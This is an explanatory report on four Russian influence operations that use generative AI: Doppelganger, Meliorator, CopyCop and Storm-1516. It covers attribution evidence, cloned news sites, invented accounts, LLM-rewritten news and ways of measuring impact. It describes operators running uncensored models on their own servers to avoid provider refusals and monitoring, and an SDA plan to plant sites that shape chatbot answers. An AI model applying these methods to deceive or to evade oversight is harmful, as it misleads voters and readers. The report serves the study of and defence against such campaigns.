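# Russian influence campaigns that use generative AI: Doppelganger, Meliorator, CopyCop and Storm-1516

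## Who runs the four operations, and how their impact is judged

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion abroad while hiding who is behind it. Russian companies and intelligence services have run many of them, and since 2022 some have used generative AI for part of the work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes, translates or rewrites text on instruction. A deepfake is a video, audio clip or image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

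Governments and researchers have documented four of these operations closely. Doppelganger publishes propaganda on cloned sites, which copy a real outlet's design and logo under a similar web address. Meliorator is software that created and ran invented accounts on X. CopyCop is a network of invented news sites that fill their pages with real news rewritten by LLMs. Storm-1516 fabricates stories about politicians, usually with a fake video as proof, and gets other people to spread them. All four promote Russia's side of the war in Ukraine, and all but Meliorator are known to have targeted particular elections.

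Several Russian state bodies appear repeatedly in the evidence. The Presidential Administration is Vladimir Putin's executive office, the FSB is the domestic security service, the GRU is military intelligence, and RT is the state broadcaster for foreign audiences.

| Operation | First known activity | Operator | Alleged state sponsor | Main targets | Task given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | 2022 | Social Design Agency, Structura, ANO Dialog | Presidential Administration | Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine, Latvia, UK, US | Images and videos for advertisements |
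| Meliorator | 2022 (development), 2023 (known posts) | RT staff and an FSB officer | FSB, with Presidential Administration money | US and other countries | Inventing account holders |
| CopyCop | Mid-2023 (AI-written news) | John Mark Dougan, with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise | GRU | US, UK, France, Germany, Canada, Moldova, Armenia | Rewriting and translating news |
| Storm-1516 | August 2023 | Disputed | GRU, perhaps also the Presidential Administration | Ukraine, US, France, Germany, Moldova, Hungary, Armenia | Fake video and audio |

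### Doppelganger and Meliorator

An attribution framework in a NATO report sorts evidence into technical traces such as server records, behaviour such as an operator's habitual tactics, and context such as timing and choice of narrative. The operators' own documents provide better evidence for Doppelganger.

Journalists and researchers had been exposing the cloned sites since 2022, as DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* (2024) recounts. The chain of command became public in September 2024, when an FBI agent applied for a warrant to seize 32 web domains. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), the agent wrote that three Russian organisations had worked under the "direction and control" of the Presidential Administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The Social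 Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm specialising in election campaigns, and Structura, a technology company next door, made the cloned sites. ANO Dialog ran separate brands that posed as independent media. The agent inferred close coordination because the same articles appeared on both sets of sites.

Ilya Gambashidze, who leads SDA, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The notes describe someone called "SVK" giving instructions and judging propaganda ideas. The agent takes SVK to be Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, and marks this and similar inferences with the words "I assess". The inference looks safe, since the notes also call the man Sergey and show him running the meetings. Linking SDA to the sites requires less interpretation, because investigators found at least 27 translation invoices with file names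 that appear to match headlines on the cloned sites, including a fake Washington Post.

A seizure warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Gambashidze's only recorded response came through a relative in the United States, who told the FBI that he considered the accusations "not completely true". A later leak gives the notes some support. According to the Gnida Project, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, it contains questions that the Presidential Administration official Sofia Zakharova wanted put to "Ilya", including why he had taken notes on all the closed meetings.

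The European Union sanctioned SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and Gambashidze in July 2023. The United States sanctioned Gambashidze, SDA, Structura and Structura's head, Nikolai Tupikin, in March 2024.

The public case about who ran Meliorator comes from US court filings of July 2024, which the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* summarises. According to the filings, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT organised the software's development because RT's leadership wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. A colleague and others began buying infrastructure for it in April 2022 while hiding that they were in Russia. In early 2023 an FSB officer set up what the filings call a "private intelligence organization", with the Presidential Administration's approval and money. RT employees joined it, and its members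 had access to the fake accounts.

These are sworn statements, but the Justice Department's summary refers to the people only by labels such as "Individual A" and "FSB Officer 1". Outsiders can check much less than in the Doppelganger case, where the FBI attached SDA's documents as exhibits.

### CopyCop and Storm-1516

Technical evidence strongly suggests that John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016, ran the CopyCop sites at least until late 2024. The security company Recorded Future named the network in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Its analysts found twelve sites that shared security certificates, page designs and hosting, and concluded that the sites "almost certainly" had the same owners. They also found strong infrastructure ties to DC Weekly, a site they attributed to Dougan. They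 were more cautious about the Russian state's role, judging that the network was "likely" operated from Russia and "likely" aligned with its government.

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, tied 293 sites to the network by how they were registered and configured. Its parent body, the SGDSN, published the report in May 2025. The oldest sites in the network are personal ones that Dougan had openly claimed, including a shop for computer equipment.

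Documents that a European intelligence service showed the Washington Post record payments to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022 onward. Catherine Belton described the more than 150 documents in an October 2024 article for the paper, which the Sun Journal carried. The payer was an officer using the cover name Yury Khoroshevsky, who was also deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow institute founded by the far-right philosopher Alexander Dugin and headed by Valery Korovin. Two unnamed European security officials, not the documents, gave the officer's real name, Yury Khoroshenky, and his posting to GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference.

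On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned the CGE and Korovin. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* states as fact that the GRU directed and funded the institute's work against the 2024 US election, including a server for AI tools and at least 100 websites. The announcement gives no evidence and does not name Dougan or Khoroshenky.

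Dougan denies all of it. He told the Post that he knew neither Korovin nor Khoroshenky, that "no one sends me money for anything", and that the documents must be fabrications. He also denied being behind sites such as DC Weekly. But in March 2024, according to Recorded Future, he told the New York Times that he owned several newly registered sites in the same network and denied only that they belonged to a Russian operation. Korovin called the claims absurd, and Dugin called any suggestion of a GRU affiliation unjustified.

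By September 2025 Recorded Future had raised its confidence, judging in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that Dougan "very likely" operated the sites with support from the CGE and the GRU. The EU sanctioned him on 15 December 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025). According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, Russia gave him a state medal that same month for his "fight in the information war", which weakens his claim to work alone.

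These sources partly repeat the same evidence. Recorded Future and VIGINUM both cite the Post and the Treasury for the GRU's role. The Council of the European Union wrote, in its reasons for the sanctions, that Dougan is "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop. The GRU link therefore depends heavily on the Post's documents and on whatever intelligence the Treasury holds. VIGINUM added two findings of its own. A conference programme from October 2022 lists a Yury Khoroshyovsky as deputy director of the CGE, at an event where Dougan and Korovin also took part. Leaked personal data for a Yury Khoroshenky with the same patronymic give the address of GRU headquarters. Even so, the agency said it could not confirm that Khoroshenky, Unit 29155 or the CGE were directly involved in Storm-1516. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025),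 issued with VIGINUM's report, more bluntly described Storm-1516 as created by Russia for its information war.

The least settled question is who makes the Storm-1516 stories. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that Microsoft considers the operation a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, while the Treasury points to the CGE. Both could be right, because VIGINUM thinks people and methods from Prigozhin's organisation moved to Storm-1516 after his death in August 2023, the month of its first known story. At least 17 of the outlets that Storm-1516 used to spread its stories had earlier served Prigozhin's network.

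Newer reporting names more people but publishes few documents. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155 paid for the servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates the group. The leak that the Gnida Project analysed also points to the Presidential Administration. In it, Zakharova and an unidentified contact share progress reports on two campaigns that the project had already attributed to Storm-1516. The project thinks it highly likely that the contact works for the GRU, which would mean that the two sponsors are cooperating.

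The project also disagrees with Recorded Future about Dougan's role. It found no clear evidence that he ran the websites from 2025 on, though it thinks he still helps to produce content, because his voice can be heard in one campaign. Recorded Future's evidence for 2025 includes a Russian server that hosts both his private projects and a site from the network. The shared server is decent evidence of a connection, but it doesn't establish who ran the sites day to day.

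### Overlapping names

Investigators found different parts of the same activity and named the parts they found. Recorded Future started from the websites and now writes "CopyCop (also known as Storm-1516)", as if the two were one network. VIGINUM started from the fabricated stories and treats CopyCop as a set of sites that Storm-1516 almost always uses. Microsoft, which coined the name Storm-1516, has called the group Neva Flood since March 2025. CopyCop is also known as False Façade and MAGAstan, and French authorities often call Doppelganger "RRN", after its site Recent Reliable News.

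In what follows, Storm-1516 means the operation as a whole, and CopyCop means the invented news sites and the production of text for them. The distinction matters because the sites and Storm-1516's stories do not always appear together. Most CopyCop articles are filler articles, meaning real news that an LLM has rewritten to make the site look like a working outlet. Few are planted stories, meaning fabricated claims made to damage a particular target. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future examined in 2025, 29 had carried only republished news. Other Russian groups also place material on CopyCop sites, and since 2025 Storm-1516 has often built a throwaway site for a single story. Recorded Future's figures for "CopyCop" may therefore cover more than the sites alone.

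### From output to votes

Claims about the impact of these operations can refer to any of five things, each of which needs its own evidence: how much they publish, how many views it gets, whether real people and politicians take it up, whether beliefs change, and whether votes change.

Output is easiest to count because it is public. VIGINUM listed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to early March 2025, and Bloomberg had found more than 190 fabricated stories by April 2026. Both totals depend on judgments about which fakes belong to the group.

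Views are harder to interpret. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Post that material from Dougan and his associates had drawn 64 million views between September 2023 and October 2024. But a view records only that a platform displayed a post, not that a person in the target country read it, and the operation's own accounts can add to the total. Outsiders mostly cannot correct the total for these problems. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, noted that knowledge of influence operations came largely from data that social media companies provided.

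Measuring uptake means separating people who share a story on their own from those the operators pay. VIGINUM found that at least one popular X account had taken money for about ten posts. Uptake by politicians is easier to spot. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated a planted story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with stolen aid money. Vance was explaining why he opposed further aid for Ukraine, but nothing shows that his opposition depended on the story.

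It is hard to measure whether a campaign changed what people believe. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour against a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the operation. Polls taken before and after a campaign can't provide that estimate, because the war, prices and domestic politics move opinion at the same time. Researchers can show a fake to half of a sample and compare the halves, but this measures its effect on people who have to watch it, which may be quite different from its effect online.

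Effects on votes are harder still to measure, because ballots are secret, a changed belief need not change a vote, and a small shift disappears in ordinary polling error. The result of an election doesn't help much either. Storm-1516 aimed several dozen items at Hungary's 2026 election, and SDA had a plan to keep Viktor Orbán in power, but he lost. These efforts might have narrowed his defeat, or widened it if the exposure of Russian meddling put voters off, and the result alone doesn't show which.

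### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who led investigations at the network analysis company Graphika, offered a way around the problem in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, grades an operation by how far it has visibly spread:

- Category One: one community on one platform.
- Category Two: one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: several communities on several platforms.
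- Category Four: mainstream media amplify it.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Investigators can apply the Breakout Scale within days, using evidence that others can check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in behaviour. That is also its main limit, because the scale covers views and uptake but not belief. By these criteria, the yacht story puts Storm-1516 in Category Five. Category Six would require either evidence that a story had prompted concrete action or a call for violence in the material itself, however few people saw it. A single successful story can also determine the category of an operation with 190 stories, regardless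 of how the others performed.

The scale suits operations designed to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure, such as AI-run personas that build relationships inside a community. Meliorator's invented Americans, who replied under a political candidate's posts, are closer to this pattern than Storm-1516's videos. A low category would be weak evidence of whether they persuaded the people they talked to.

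## Cloned news sites and invented accounts: Doppelganger and Meliorator

### One article on the fake Washington Post

The files of the Social Design Agency (SDA), which made Doppelganger's cloned sites, include a translation invoice dated 18 December 2023 that lists six texts by file name, one of them "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles". An FBI agent later found an article with almost the same headline, plus the words "like a House of Cards", on a copy of the Washington Post's website. The agent's affidavit for the US Department of Justice and archived copies of the site make it possible to reconstruct how such an article got from Moscow to an American reader.

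The invoice suggests that SDA paid to have the text translated into English, presumably from Russian. To look convincing, the fake Post used a web address that ended in ".pm" instead of ".com". The operators leased dozens of similar addresses for copies of Der Spiegel, Bild, Reuters and other outlets, using the names of four invented customers. They often paid in cryptocurrency and logged in mostly during Moscow business hours.

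The page had the Post's layout, logo and slogan, and its menus led to the real newspaper. It also took some of its side columns from the real site, so an article accusing the Democrats of planning election fraud appeared beside a genuine Post story about Russian influence operations. As DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) recounts, the operators published the "House of Cards" piece and many others under the name of Loveday Morris, a real Post reporter who had written none of them. Cloning a page this way needs no generative AI, because a browser downloads the page's code and images every time it displays it, and anyone can save those files and put them on another server. Fraudsters who imitate banks have long done this.

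Readers were unlikely to find the clones by chance, because search engines generally did not index them and the bare address led to a blank page or an error. Only the full link to a particular article worked, so the operators had to distribute it themselves. They did this partly through fake social media accounts that posed as Americans and posted the link in comments. SDA's instructions for one article describe an invented American "living in a small town" and supply comments in English for that person to post. A manual for a campaign in Ukraine called for ten comments and three teasers with every article. The operators also bought advertisements, and VIGINUM counted more than 600 sponsored posts on over 160 Facebook pages in the first half of 2023.

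Doppelganger's links led to the clones indirectly. Recorded Future's *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"* (2023) traced links to articles on fake Ukrainian news sites through two intermediate pages. A platform that checks the link in a post therefore sees an unremarkable address instead of the clone. The operators can also filter visitors by location, which hides the propaganda from investigators outside the target country. They sometimes got this wrong. In the spring of 2024, some of Doppelganger's English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors with a French internet address.

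### Where AI came in

All of this worked without generative AI, and the evidence that Doppelganger used it is limited to particular materials. Facebook pages with names such as "CNN California" and "California BBC" ran advertisements attacking American politicians, and the FBI agent concluded from Meta's records that the operators had apparently used AI tools to make images and videos for them. On the fake Post, DFRLab found an AI-generated picture of Joe Biden losing a footrace to Donald Trump. It served as an inexpensive political cartoon, illustrating an opinion rather than offering proof of an event.

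The evidence for AI-written articles was weak at first. In December 2023 Recorded Future judged that Election Watch, an invented American outlet in the network, was probably using AI. A detection tool rated one article as 66 per cent machine-written, but such tools are unreliable, as the analysts acknowledged. They also pointed to vague headlines, frequent use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion", all of which also appear in human writing. Nine months later, the affidavit made their judgement much more credible. OpenAI's records linked five email accounts to the purchase of AI services for Doppelganger's articles and comments. Someone had used one of those accounts on the same device as 37 other email accounts, including one named after Election Watch.

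OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could examine how the operators used its models. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024), first published in a report that May, describes four groups of banned accounts that worked differently enough to suggest separate teams:

- One group wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, which fake accounts posted on X and on 9GAG, a site for sharing memes.
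- Another translated Russian articles into English and French for Recent Reliable News (RRN), Doppelganger's main invented outlet, and wrote comments to go with them.
- A team working in French generated, proofread and corrected articles for a French-language site.
- A team working in German turned articles from one of the network's sites into short Facebook posts.

Some of the operators also asked for cartoons of European politicians who had criticised Russia, and the models refused. The Russian articles appeared to be original compositions, so in that group the model was doing the kind of work SDA had been paying translators to do a few months earlier. The memes and videos that went out with the comments do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models, and some of the memes were years old. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covers five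 operations from several countries, similarly found that AI gave the operators more text with fewer language mistakes than they could have managed alone, but that all of them mixed it with older kinds of material.

People still did much of the writing. Janna Ulyanova interviewed a former employee of ANO Dialog, which ran Doppelganger's invented outlets, for *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*. He had joined in 2023 from MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russia's diplomats. He said that translators earned 80,000 roubles a month and writers 100,000 to 120,000, and that a French or German team had eight to twelve writers, who received lists of themes to cover. He is a single anonymous witness, but his lists matched internal documents leaked from SDA. He said most of the students did not believe what they wrote and stayed for the money.

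*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, gives the most recent account of the staff, based on hacked correspondence between SDA and the Presidential Administration. It describes a team of hundreds that includes MGIMO graduates and Foreign Ministry staff. The team's designers make deepfakes, and its political strategists use AI to work out which issues are most sensitive in each country. Readers never see this research and outside investigators can hardly detect it, so counts of AI-written posts may understate how much the operation uses AI. Those counts also would not show whether the research improves the propaganda.

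### What SDA reported to the Kremlin

The correspondence also shows that SDA presented its results in a folder intended for the Presidential Administration, called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". The folder held reposts of the story about Volodymyr Zelensky's yachts, as well as articles debunking it. It also contained reports on the Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in the autumn of 2023, and on a fake video in which Turkish nationalists threatened visitors to the Paris Olympics.

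A file like this is good evidence of what SDA wanted credit for, but not of what it achieved. The yacht story was Storm-1516's, so SDA may have worked with that operation or simply claimed another team's success. The problem is clearer with the debunkings, which SDA filed like any other publication. An article that exposes a fake spreads the claim to people who had never heard of it, but also tells them that it is false.

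The earlier documents follow the same pattern. One of them, quoted in the affidavit, summarises 15 publications about Doppelganger by Meta, Le Monde, the Washington Post and others. It presents them as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". SDA also kept dashboards of public opinion and used their trends to measure its success, although opinion changes for many other reasons.

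Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studied a separate set of hacked SDA files that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung had received in 2024 (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", Rid argued that the agency exaggerated its impact to its funders and that anxious Western coverage helped it do so. Two years later, The Insider judged the team to have had "more failures than successes".

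### How many people saw it

Independent measurements mostly support that judgement. In late 2023 Recorded Future was tracking more than 2,000 fake Doppelganger accounts. Over 800 of them were promoting the cloned Ukrainian sites, and its analysts found negligible views, likes, replies and reposts.

OpenAI published more detailed figures. A typical post from the campaign on 9GAG received 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Other users often called the accounts bots. A typical post on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, a pattern that real readers are unlikely to produce. OpenAI placed the activity in Category Two, the second-lowest level of the Breakout Scale. The company has an interest in finding that its product did little harm, but votes and shares are public, and its figures are consistent with Recorded Future's.

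At least one Doppelganger account was an exception and drew a large audience. MyPride, an invented outlet that posed as a site for LGBTQ Americans while attacking LGBTQ activism, had a companion Instagram account called PrideWave. DFRLab found that some of PrideWave's posts had more than 500,000 views and thousands of likes. PrideWave attracted followers with memes, while a similar account for a site aimed at Jewish Americans didn't use memes and drew far less engagement. These figures don't measure how many of PrideWave's viewers went on to read MyPride's articles or noticed a political message at all. But they are a reason not to describe Doppelganger's reach as nil, especially since studies that follow links to its websites could easily miss people who only looked at the memes.

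SDA's plans went far beyond these results. One document set a target of 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany. Another proposed 200 accounts on X, four for each American state, with a million subscribers within a year. Many descriptions of the operation include such numbers, but they are only what the agency hoped to do or wanted to sell.

### The seizures and what followed

On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 Doppelganger domains. Its legal case rested on money laundering and trademark infringement, not on whether the articles were false. American companies had leased out or administered the domains, and several of the people and firms behind the operation were under US sanctions, so prosecutors treated payments from abroad for the domains as money laundering. The copies of American news sites infringed registered trademarks.

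DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, all created within a day of the seizures. They included RRN and other invented outlets, which kept their old names but had new endings to their addresses. Several used the same Google Analytics accounts as the seized sites, which ties them to the same operators. The new sites also carried over the old articles and kept publishing at the same pace. RRN alone had more than 31,000 articles by the end of that month, counting each language version separately. Some of the Spanish versions closely resembled the output of the translation service DeepL.

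The seizures therefore had little effect on output. Their effect on reach is harder to judge because reach was already low. DFRLab found no evidence that the new sites were spreading widely on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts associated with them.

Doppelganger was still active two years later. In October 2026 the security company Alethea reported a new campaign aimed at the US midterms, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), more than 50 X accounts posing as Israelis and French voters posted in three waves between 7 and 9 October. Over 1,000 other accounts then reposted these messages in unrelated conversations an estimated 150,000 times. Many of the links led through a chain of redirects to copies of Le Parisien, Le Point and the Israeli site Walla! News. The operators had registered the web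 addresses for all three copies on one day in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months.

The method and its results had hardly changed since 2022. By 10 October X's suspensions had reduced the visible reposts to about 38,000, and Alethea found that individual posts drew little authentic engagement. Search engines had generally missed the earlier clones, but Google had indexed the new fabricated articles. Alethea warns that chatbots, particularly xAI's Grok, could now cite them in answers about the elections.

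*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked SDA files, the latest from April 2026. Under the name "Project 2026", SDA proposed a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, along with media outlets and fake think tanks, to influence search results and the answers of AI chatbots. The sites would not need many human readers if chatbots repeated their claims to people who asked questions. The files are proposals and screenshots, and SDA's record is a good reason to doubt its forecasts. Still, downvotes on 9GAG would not show whether this plan was working. Testing it would mean asking chatbots the same questions over time and checking which sources they used.

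On 16 November 2026 the European Union listed SDA and 24 of its employees under its rules against Russian destabilisation (Martin 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the employees. Unlike the EU's earlier sanctions on SDA, the new listing would let the EU ban transactions involving physical infrastructure such as servers. Access to servers matters more to the operation than any one web address, which it can replace within a day.

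### Inside Meliorator

Doppelganger's fake accounts were mostly used to spread links, while Meliorator, the software that RT staff used on X, was designed to produce accounts that could pass for ordinary people over a longer period. Six American, Dutch and Canadian agencies analyzed Meliorator in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) and found accounts posting to or about the United States, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel.

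An operator worked in a control panel called Brigadir. Its two main tabs were "souls", which held the invented identities, and "thoughts", which held the actions they could perform. To create a soul, the operator chose a type of person and filled in as many details as seemed useful. The back end, called Taras, supplied the rest, including a location, political views and a life story, then registered the account on X and stored the identity in a database. In the "thoughts" tab, the operator could have one soul or a group of them like, repost or comment on something, with a video or link attached.

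The accounts came in three kinds. The most active had a full profile, with a photograph, a cover image and a short biography indicating the person's politics. Others had little more than a username and served mainly to like posts already circulating. For the third kind, the operators used data collected by a web crawler. These accounts were very active, gathered followers, and repeated disinformation from both bots and real users. The agencies thought they looked the most legitimate and described them as having no ties to AI.

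The agencies call Meliorator "AI-enhanced", but most of its functions are ordinary automation:

| Function | Method | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile photographs | AI-made images for the fullest profiles | Yes, according to the agencies |
| Names and biographies | Operator's choices, completed by an algorithm and a tool called Faker | Doubtful |
| Topic and framing of messages | Matched to the type of account | Unspecified |
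| Likes, reposts and comments | Stored scenarios | No sign of it |
| Apparent location | A connection through the country where the person supposedly lived | No |
| X's emailed login codes | A script that read them on the operators' own mail server | No |

Even the first two rows are less clear than they look. The agencies write that Meliorator used Faker to generate photographs and biographical details. Faker is a common name for free programming tools that fill test databases with random names and addresses. These tools usually assemble the details from lists and contain no AI model. An image generator may well have produced the photographs, but Faker's presence in the code is not evidence that one did.

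The advisory identifies no language model in the software either. Meliorator could receive and answer direct messages, but it generally avoided them to limit the need for real-time replies. This suggests the developers did not have, or did not trust, a chatbot that could keep up a conversation. If so, the souls were better suited to making an opinion look popular than to winning over individuals.

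On 9 July 2024, the day the agencies published their findings, the Justice Department announced that it had seized the two domains the bots used for email and that the FBI had searched 968 accounts on X. X suspended the accounts. Losing the domains made it harder for the operators to create new accounts, since each one needed an email address to receive X's codes.

The advisory gives no numbers for views, replies or real followers, so the reach of Meliorator's accounts is unknown. The seizures removed the software's addresses but not its code, which already contained references to Facebook and Instagram. It is unclear whether RT or the FSB has used the software since then.

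## Rewriting the news with language models: CopyCop

Doppelganger's clones rely on the reputation of real newspapers. CopyCop's sites have invented names, such as Flyover Beacon and the Miami Chronicle, so they need fresh news every day to look like working outlets. An LLM produces this filler by rewriting real news articles.

### The production line

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from prompt leaks, which are parts of the operators' instructions or the model's replies left in published articles by mistake. Some of the earliest appeared on DC Weekly, a fake American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes leaks in which a model scored source articles for importance. A Fox News piece about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75 because it might affect "public trust in government agencies". A piece about a threat to police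 officers also scored 75, even though, according to the model's explanation, it might have no global implications. The operators presumably published the highest-scoring articles, but the leaks don't show whether software applied a cut-off or a person looked over the scores informally.

The model then rewrites the chosen article with a political slant that depends on the source. On a site called Great British Geopolitics, Recorded Future found more than 90 articles that still contained an instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of them were rewrites of articles from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. Other articles contained instructions to be cynical about the US government and NATO, and to treat Russia, Donald Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favourably.

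CopyCop takes less than a day to rewrite and publish a news article. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes what happened to an Epoch Times article of 16 May 2024 about terrorism and the southern US border. By the next day, Flyover Beacon and the Harrisburg Chronicle had each published a version, with different headlines and text. Both used an image file whose name still contained the original headline, which let the analysts trace the source.

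The articles appear under the names of invented journalists. The analysts counted 1,041 of these names on 120 sites, and most sites had exactly ten. The journalists' biographies were almost certainly AI-written too, and repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". Publication appeared to be automated, because the earlier sites had uploaded new articles every 60 minutes.

The operators register sites in batches and leave them idle or fill them with filler articles until they need somewhere to publish a planted story. Recorded Future thinks people write most of the planted stories, but the operators also run some of them through a language model. In June 2025, Silver City News ran an "exclusive" claiming that Russia was preparing a huge attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a note saying that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise.

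### DC Weekly before and after AI

Before DC Weekly began using AI in September 2023, it copied articles word for word, largely from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and changed little except the name of the outlet. On 20 September the wording became original, while the facts, quotations and images still matched articles published elsewhere that day. One of the new articles carried a notice that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. The notice is good evidence that the operators used an OpenAI model, but weaker evidence that the model was GPT-3, because models often misidentify themselves.

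This abrupt switch let Wack and colleagues compare the same propaganda site with and without AI. They had downloaded nearly all of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which made the measured increase smaller.

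They also tested whether the site's coverage had become more varied. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch.

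The paper treats this as evidence of broader coverage, but an average over articles measures how much each article mixes topics. A site that published one article only about crime, one only about football and one only about Ukraine would score zero despite covering three topics. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, DC Weekly depended on a few outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards, it could take a mainstream or Russian article and use the model to translate and slant it. Guns and crime also featured more heavily, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

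The researchers also tested whether the articles were persuasive, in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and summarized the main claim of each. Participants rated how far they agreed with the claim and how credible they found the website. Reading an article from either period raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but neither this difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant. This result is fairly impressive for the AI versions, because the older articles were copies of work by experienced propagandists and partisan writers.

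The study can't establish that AI caused the rise in output. The operators may have hired people, received more money or changed their plans in the same month, and Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out other internal changes. The news also changed when Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch. The survey avoids the effect of changing news by keeping to one subject, but with only ten articles from each period it could easily miss a small loss of persuasiveness. Because participants had to read the articles, the survey also doesn't measure how many people opened them on the site.

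### Models on the operators' own servers

In early 2024, leaks on CopyCop's sites still pointed to OpenAI. That October, the Washington Post reported that the operators were running models on their own servers. OpenAI could examine what Doppelganger's staff asked its models to do and ban their accounts, but nobody outside the operation can monitor a model that the operators have downloaded. The operators can also choose an "uncensored" version, which other developers have modified so that it no longer refuses requests.

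Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that CopyCop was very likely using uncensored versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Its evidence comes partly from John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow whom it considers the sites' operator. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia. He mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. Later that year, a French television interview showed a script on his screen that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for a chatbot interface on a web address linked to him. Hackers have since published Dougan's messages, which confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise paid him, according to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation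 "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026).

The evidence that CopyCop used a self-hosted model is strong, but the evidence for which model it used is weaker. That evidence consists of Dougan's remark and model output leaked in February 2025, which gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future is also inconsistent about the version. Its summary of findings names Llama 3, but its detailed discussion says the closest match is a model based on Llama 3.1, and gives that version's cutoff as March 2023. It then proposes two candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, whose full names both include "Llama 3", so the analysts probably meant Llama 3. Neither version's cutoff exactly matches the leaked date, but model output about cutoffs is often wrong.

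Leaving OpenAI may have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and some CopyCop pages consist of a model's request for clarification, including one that described the text as "not entirely clear" and requested more context. Recorded Future attributes such mistakes to the uncensored models, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the operators had also published dozens of leaked prompts while they were using OpenAI. A person who read each article before publication would have caught most of these errors, whichever model produced them.

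### Ten instructions in a French article

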